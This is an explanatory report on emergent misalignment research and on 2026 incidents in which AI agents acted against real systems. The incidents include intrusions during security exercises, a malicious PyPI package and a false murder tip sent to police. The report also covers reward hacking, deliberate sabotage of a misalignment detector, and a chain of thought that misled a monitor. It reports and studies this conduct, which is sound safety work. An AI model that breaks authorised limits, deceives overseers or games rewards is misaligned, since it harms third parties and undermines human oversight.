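At least in GPT-4.1, the classroom setting had partly hidden the effect rather than prevented it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the class control with that model and found almost no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, adding that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes, the average share of harmful answers rose to 7.1%. With the same wording, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

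### Bad advice, wrong trivia and bad rewards

Training on other kinds of wrong answers can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

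The same team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. In the earlier experiments, another model had written the bad examples, so the trained model might have been copying traces of a malicious character in that text. That cannot explain the o3-mini result, because o3-mini produced the bad answers itself and the reward was only a number.

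*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found the effect even in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced it by training models on only 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, three versions of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.07 before training, 0.71 after training on the trivia answers and 0.39 after training on insecure code. These figures are high partly because the researchers kept only the worst of ten answers to each question. The trained models also described themselves as more harmful, although nobody had shown them examples of their own behaviour.

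### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features. Each feature is active on only a small part of text, and researchers work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

The search had three steps:

1. Record how active each of 2.1 million features is on 44 test questions, before and after training on bad answers.
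2. Take the 1,000 candidates that stood out for their increase.
3. Add each candidate to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and subtract it from those of the harmful models, to see whether the answers change.

Ten features had the most influence. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models much less harmful. The change in this feature also separated the harmful models from the harmless ones without error in the set the researchers examined. Several of the other features were linked to sarcasm.

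The proposed explanation is that training on bad answers strengthens a bad character that the model had already learned in pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening it improves the model's predictions of the training answers. This also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some reasoning models' chains of thought.

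OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that had weakened. The one that weakened most is normally very active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought every harmful model's misalignment score below 1%. Lu and colleagues reduced persona drift within a conversation in a similar way.

These interventions show that the features can cause harmful answers, not just correlate with them. Calling them "persona" features is still an interpretation of the passages that activate them. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of misconduct, and none matched the effect of any single feature. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

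### A general solution that is easier to learn

The persona account doesn't explain why a model becomes broadly harmful when it could learn to write insecure code and stay harmless elsewhere. The training examples contain only code, so a model that is harmful everywhere can match them as well as one that is harmful only in its code. Something other than the examples must favour the broadly harmful model.

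Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general solution is easier for training to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the examples with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps working when the weights are disturbed. The general solution did better on both. A narrow solution has to include both a harmful habit and a condition for when to use it, so it would plausibly take more learning.

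Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by another route. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, each time varying the size of the training steps over the run in a different way. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, some run should have matched the others on the training examples while giving less harmful answers on other topics. None did so to a meaningful degree, and harmfulness mostly depended on how well the model had learned the bad advice. This fits the view that narrow solutions are hard to find, but the researchers varied only the training schedule, for one model and one set of examples, and all the runs may have reached the same solution.

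This account is compatible with the persona explanation. It gives a reason why training would strengthen a general trait, and the persona features may be that trait.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) proposed that a model becomes most harmful on questions it already represents in a similar way to the training data. They objected to treating the effect as mysterious and to describing it in terms of evil characters.

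They measured this before any harmful training. The original model read each training prompt, and the researchers averaged its activations to get a central point, *μ*. They then recorded its activations *a* for each of 822 test questions and calculated:

distance = 1 − cos(*a*, *μ*)

The cosine is 1 when *a* and *μ* point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a small distance means the model represents the question much like the training prompts. After the harmful training, another AI model scored each of the trained model's answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers sorted the questions by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and compared the groups.

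The result is a rank correlation, which depends only on order. It would be −1 if each more distant group of questions drew less harmful answers than the one before, and 0 if there were no trend. The average over 12 combinations of model and training data was −0.73. For the same models before harmful training, it was −0.07, so the trend was not just due to nearer questions inviting bad answers from any model.

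The −0.73 figure comes from averaging over groups of questions, which removes much of the variation between individual questions, so distance predicts any single answer less well than the figure suggests. For the three sets of bad advice, though not for the insecure code, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The AI judge's scores matched human scores only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.6. When the researchers paraphrased questions or added random tokens to them, distance no longer predicted how the answers changed, although a direction they had fitted to the harmfulness scores predicted the changes moderately well.

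An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is consistent with the main result. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The trained model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

Li and colleagues then tested two rival ideas. The first was that all emergently misaligned models share one harmful direction in their activations. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found very similar directions in models trained on different data, and Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. But between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those directions were unrelated. Removing a shared direction should make any of these models safer.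 They tried it on a model trained on bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the same model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the harmful answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all such models share a single direction. Format seems to matter as well as content. When the researchers rewrote the same material as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average.

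The second idea was that the model turns into an evil character. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil. Harmfulness fell with distance in the trained models, with an average correlation of −0.75. The prompted models showed no consistent pattern, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to +0.69 and averaging −0.08.

This is good evidence against a complete change of character. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, in which training strengthens certain features to some degree. Those features could be more active on questions that resemble the training data, but Li and colleagues did not measure them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a similar idea with "conditional personas", characters that a model adopts only when the right cues are present.

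### Other explanations and a deciding test

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that fine-tuning might also damage the model's earlier safety training and let older tendencies return. The best evidence that this isn't the full explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This model gave harmful answers in a few narrow areas from the start, but became broadly harmful only after training on bad answers. In reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training were affected more, so safety training may give some protection.

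*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a doubt about all these experiments. The researchers produced emergent misalignment, but small features of the training data changed the results a great deal. A few good examples seemed at first to cure the models almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models harmful and then harmless again. Wang and colleagues had reported a similarly quick cure, in which 120 examples of secure code reduced harmful answers to 0.1%. It is worth checking whether answer length played a part there.

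*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* concludes that the cause remains contested, partly because researchers have used different training set-ups and so cannot test one explanation against another. A better test would apply the rival measures to the same model. Before training, researchers would calculate each question's distance from the training data. During training, they would hold the toxic persona feature at its normal level. If the model learned to write insecure code but stayed harmless on other subjects, the feature would be necessary for the harmful behaviour to spread. If the model still became harmful on questions close to the training data, that would favour the distance account. To test the claim about easier solutions, researchers could penalise changes in the model's other answers, then remove the penalty and see whether further training on the same code makes it broadly harmful.

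The evidence so far favours the view that training strengthens general traits, but that their effect depends heavily on how closely a question resembles the training data.

### Wider misconduct after reward hacking

In these experiments, the researchers trained for the bad behaviour directly. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which a model learned to cheat during ordinary-looking reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned reward hacking, as they expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and hide its aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the study itself, it produced a deliberately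 weak tool for detecting misalignment.

Further training on human preferences only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

Changing the instructions worked better. During training, the researchers told the model in the system prompt that the shortcuts were allowed, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misconduct.

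This resembles the class control, and the idea of a prompt as evidence about a character helps to explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonest character cheats 90% of the time whatever the instructions are. A helpful assistant cheats 2% of the time when cheating is forbidden, 10% when the prompt does not mention it and 80% when it is allowed. Each time training rewards a cheat, the odds that the character is dishonest rise by a different factor:

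| Instruction | Calculation | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating forbidden | 0.90 / 0.02 | 45 |
| Not mentioned | 0.90 / 0.10 | 9 |
| Cheating allowed | 0.90 / 0.80 | 1.1 |

A model that cheats despite a ban is learning to break rules, while one that cheats with permission is learning little about its character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Meta's Llama 3.3. It used 103 programming problems with faulty tests, so a correct solution would fail and the model had to cheat to pass. Only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned on tests of other conduct. When the prompt stated that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the cheating models scored about the same as those that had never cheated. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from giving the model permission to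 cheat, so the remedy may depend on the model or the set-up.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission to cheat in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Evidently, what a model says about a behaviour does not reliably predict what it will learn from practising it.

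Reward hacking does not always lead to general malice. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no harmful answers to their standard questions. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) described a much larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model from the company's large Opus class on 80 real training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulations, the model took serious unauthorised actions to obtain a high score, which it had never done before this training. But where no score was in view, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or sabotage of research. The model seemed to pursue reward single-mindedly, which fits poorly with the idea that training had strengthened a toxic character.

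### From fine-tuning experiments to released products

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, every training example was bad. A company's training data would contain far fewer bad examples, and mixing in good ones reduces the effect. In tests by Wang and colleagues, harmful answers appeared only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code in the training data was bad. The toxic persona feature was more active even when only 5% of the data was bad, which suggests that developers could use it as an early warning.

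But the lower rates can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the standard questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
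| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only plain questions would conclude that these models were nearly harmless. Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave harmful answers in about 0.4% of cases with the Python format.

Inoculation prompting can leave similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt telling it to be evil, which gave the model a reason for the flaws. It then behaved well with no system prompt, but some harmless prompts brought the misconduct back. One of the most effective was an instruction not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of a post. This was much like the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies, though the resemblance does not show that Grok had similar training. The same prompt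 had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1, so an instruction can be safe for one model and not for another.

Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude, according to The Decoder, so this weakness could matter in practice, though it may be smaller there. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, only the exact training prompt triggered harmful answers, in 11.6% of cases. When it learned from another model's answers, the rate was 21.6%, and similar prompts also triggered harmful answers.

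None of these studies traces harmful behaviour in a released product to emergent misalignment. The nearest example is an internal version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had given no safety training. It sometimes volunteered dangerous advice to vulnerable users. Nobody had intended this, and Wang and colleagues think it probably spread from the model's training to be helpful. Anthropic's experiments are closer to production because they used the company's own training environments, although the first relied on hints and the second on environments chosen for their flaws. Qi and colleagues tentatively consider reward hacking a plausible contributor to several cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents in 2026. Anthropic investigated its own incidents but could not identify a single root cause.

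## Claude agents acting on real websites and systems in 2026

In 2026, Claude models working as agents acted on real websites and systems in ways Anthropic had not intended. During four security exercises, they broke into the systems of outside organisations. In a separate test, a model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. Anthropic first blamed the break-ins mainly on a faulty test set-up, but six weeks later, after closer study, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

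### Four security exercises with a live internet connection

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how good its models are at hacking. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a piece of secret information called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises in which the four incidents occurred. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

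Anthropic began checking its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

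| Model | Why it left the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user records and altered some of them | The company's system stopped responding |
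| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through PyPI, a public library of Python software | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

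Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, and Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects, because the model had accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September, it was most worried about Mythos 5's conduct.

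### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). Security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing target was not proof that a model had left the simulation. Anthropic did criticise how far Mythos 5 had gone. The model spent most of its run trying to open a PyPI account and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number.

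The July explanation relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, in which Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. It now identified two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

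Anthropic had seen milder forms of both in earlier tests. In a simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

Mythos 5 came close to recognising its situation early in the run, when it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which was the correct year. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

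### Testing whether Mythos 5 misread the evidence

Anthropic's researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted to a separate, fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not considered the question for the other 27%.

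Some difference is reasonable, because the fresh copies lacked the context of the exercise. A model that has been given a false statement about its environment can reasonably doubt the first few signs against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt makes a simulation 99 times more likely than the real internet, and that each sign of reality is three times more likely on the real internet. The chance that the internet is real is then 45% after four independent signs, 71% after five, and over 99% after ten. A good simulation would reproduce many of these signs together, so they should count for less than in this example, but they should still count. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 hardly changed its conclusion over more than 1,800 actions.

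The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. As evidence of possible harm accumulated, that figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later recovered to about 30%.

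Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would see, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. When it conceded a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

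These answers are uncertain evidence about what happened during the run, because the model's responses changed with the wording of the question and a model may not be able to report why it acted. The contradictions do show that at least some of its statements were unreliable.

The researchers got more direct evidence about the model's actions by cutting the transcript shortly before an important decision, changing the clues about whether the setting was real, and letting the model continue. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the setting was real raised the share of runs in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whether the researchers added signs that the setting was real, added signs that it was simulated, or left the clues unchanged.

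Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet had a large effect. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This is evidence of recklessness even if the model believed the internet was probably simulated, because a serious possibility of harming someone should have made it more cautious.

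Another test measured the effect of reminding the model that only systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers varied how many turns before a harmful action they inserted the reminder.

| Model turns between reminder and action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model followed the instruction when it was the last thing in its input, but often stopped following it after a few turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The same pattern appeared in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model.

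The evidence from Mythos 5's internal activations is weaker. The researchers used one tool that turns activations into short written descriptions and another that measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. Of 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, 44 had descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. Activations linked to words such as "probably" appeared at 11.6% of positions when the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a comparison set. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves.

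One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's chain of thought led it to classify the activity as harmless. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left the actions visible, the monitor flagged about half.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, which often used other AI models to classify the answers. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript for outsiders to examine. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to other transcripts and to Anthropic employees.

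### Different mistakes by the three models

Anthropic studied Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model in depth. It made only a preliminary assessment of the early Opus 4.6, which had tried eight times to abandon its task, without success. All three models studied in depth attacked real systems, but their stated reasons differed.

| Model | What its reasoning stated | What changed its conduct |
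|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | An unambiguous statement that the system was real, or a very recent reminder of the task's limits |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica built for the exercise | A way to give up, or an explicit statement in its reasoning that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | A notice or instruction that forbade access |

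The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. During the run, the model labelled only 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, whereas fresh copies of it judged 66% of the same evidence that way. When questioned later, the model always admitted at least some bias.

This model's decision to stop had been one of the reassuring findings in July. It was the newest of the three, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers reran the transcript from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions were closely linked,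 it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The same model's original prompt had not given it the option to end a broken task without a penalty. When the researchers added an instruction allowing this, the model abandoned the task within four turns of its target disappearing in every run.

When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether its target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time, so it was not generally mistaking the internet for a simulation. It also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It almost never raised the question of authorisation unprompted, but when the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's working systems, it always acknowledged that its actions were not authorised.

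Reruns with altered clues confirmed that permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than realism did. The model continued to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in 67% when a record was added showing that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read information. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

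### Harmful actions in simulated repeats

Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents and tested eight models on them. One simulation was a security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Another set of simulations used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its environment.

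| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the security exercise but not in the other tasks, where Sonnet 4.6 crossed the boundary more often. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but each still took a severely harmful action in about a third of the security exercises. The older Opus 4.6 did so in about a fifth.

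These percentages do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in normal use, because another AI system ran the tests and actively tried to provoke misconduct. Nobody knows how often users give models impossible tasks with unclear limits. Whenever a model caused severe harm, it stated in its reasoning that the environment or the people in it were fake. That was correct in these tests, unlike in the original incidents, so evaluation awareness makes the results hard to interpret. A model that harms only simulated people may still be dangerous if it cannot reliably tell when people are real.

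### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It first checked whether reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning. Mild forms of this reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes, often when a model noticed a rule and argued that breaking it was technically acceptable. If training had consistently rewarded this, the rate should have risen during training, but it fell in Mythos 5 and stayed roughly level in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

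A rarer pattern, closer to the incident, appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card and justified this by saying it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Many of these episodes came from flawed computer tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. The websites were imitations, so the model was right that its environment was simulated. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations may make models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

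The best evidence about training comes from tasks designed to teach models when to stop. Developers make an existing task impossible with a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

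Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks "a mistake stemming from imperfect information". In a later experiment, researchers continued training a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning, using more of those tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

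This is evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it does not explain where the bias came from. The second original version also differed from the first in that its rewards penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that learns to ask fewer questions might also check less often whether it has permission, though Anthropic has not reported testing this separately.

Reward hacking is another possible cause. In a simulation of a different attack, none of the eight models attacked an outside company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This shows that training a model to cheat can cause such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

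### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

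The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the restrictions from Anthropic's report. They prohibited:

- logging in
- creating accounts
- entering personal data
- making purchases
- submitting anything destructive.

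The instructions contained no general ban on submitting forms. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information, adding, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page did not describe the killer.

A model that has to perform an example task on a page with a form is likely to fill in the form, so the gap in the list made this mistake much easier to make. The model might also have taken "destructive" to mean damaging a website. But no list can cover every page on the internet, and even without a specific rule, a person given the same job would probably know not to invent evidence about a murder.

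Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future tests.

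According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Persistence explains the false tip about the Philadelphia homicide less well, because nothing is known to have blocked Claude there.

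Anthropic considers all these cases much less severe than the security incidents, with minimal real-world effects. But they weaken its September assessment that the misconduct in the security exercises was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack a system. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that the detailed examples came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. The models went past limits without being told to attack anything, though they did not repeat the worst conduct from the exercises.

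Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for web search and computer use.

OpenAI had a comparable problem with a model designed to work for long periods. Its training had made it persistent, which led to actions the company did not want, and OpenAI paused access to the model. In September, as Fortune notes, the company disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Сизов describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information. Anthropic's four security incidents each involved only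 one agent. At both companies, the persistence that helps agents finish difficult work became harmful when they should have given up.

### Operational failure or misconduct

There is a strong case for blaming the way Anthropic and Irregular ran the security exercises. Properly isolated environments would have prevented the models from reaching outside organisations. The models had false information about the internet, no limits on where to search and, in at least two cases, no working way to give up. Simple changes to the instructions also had large effects in the reruns. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, Anthropic likewise thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures it reported in October, although it points out that users give models ambiguous tasks every day.

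The set-up does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same situation. Anthropic gave several models the transcript of Mythos 5's run up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. In repeated trials, Mythos 5 declined to continue on its next turn about 23% of the time, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always declined. These tests covered only one turn and used another model's actions, so they do not show how Sonnet 5 or Opus 5 would have behaved over a whole run. Opus 5 almost never declined when the researchers gave it the internal research model's transcript instead.

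The misconfiguration made it possible for the models to harm outsiders, and poor instructions made this more likely. But Mythos 5 also continued when other models stopped, and its behaviour barely changed when there were stronger signs that the systems were real. Anthropic's later view, that both the models' behaviour and the set-up were at fault, therefore fits the evidence better than its July explanation. The main criticism of Opus 4.7 is that it failed to check whether it had permission. The published evidence does not show whether the Philadelphia tip resulted from a poor choice by the model or a badly written task, because Anthropic has not reported rerunning that test with a rule against submitting forms.

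## Why tests before release missed these behaviours

Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 before releasing it in October 2025, nine months before the model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip. OpenAI tested the flattering ChatGPT update, and Microsoft tested a chatbot in India before launching the new Bing. Such tests can miss a behaviour because there are too few trials, because the trials are unlike real use, because the model detects that it is being tested, or because nobody measures it. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, running more trials won't reveal a behaviour that nobody is measuring.

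### Too few trials

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful in any one answer. If the developer tests 1,000 independent answers, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is (1 − 0.00001)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 99%. After release, the same model will show the behaviour about 100 times in ten million answers.

| Trials | Chance of missing the behaviour |
|---|---|
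| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

If a model gives *n* answers in a test without a failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 failures in ten million answers.

Calculator hacking, in which OpenAI's models did sums in the browser and presented them as searches, was more common than the behaviour in this example. GPT-5.4 did it in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers. At that rate, a test of 1,000 typical answers would still have missed it 70% of the time. But rarity is a poor explanation for why tests missed the flattering update. Users noticed the change within days, so a few dozen suitable questions would probably have revealed it.

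Many tests also take only one answer to each question, so they can miss failures that appear in only some of a model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models with safety training on 313 harmful requests. When the researchers took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

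Taking 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also tried a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

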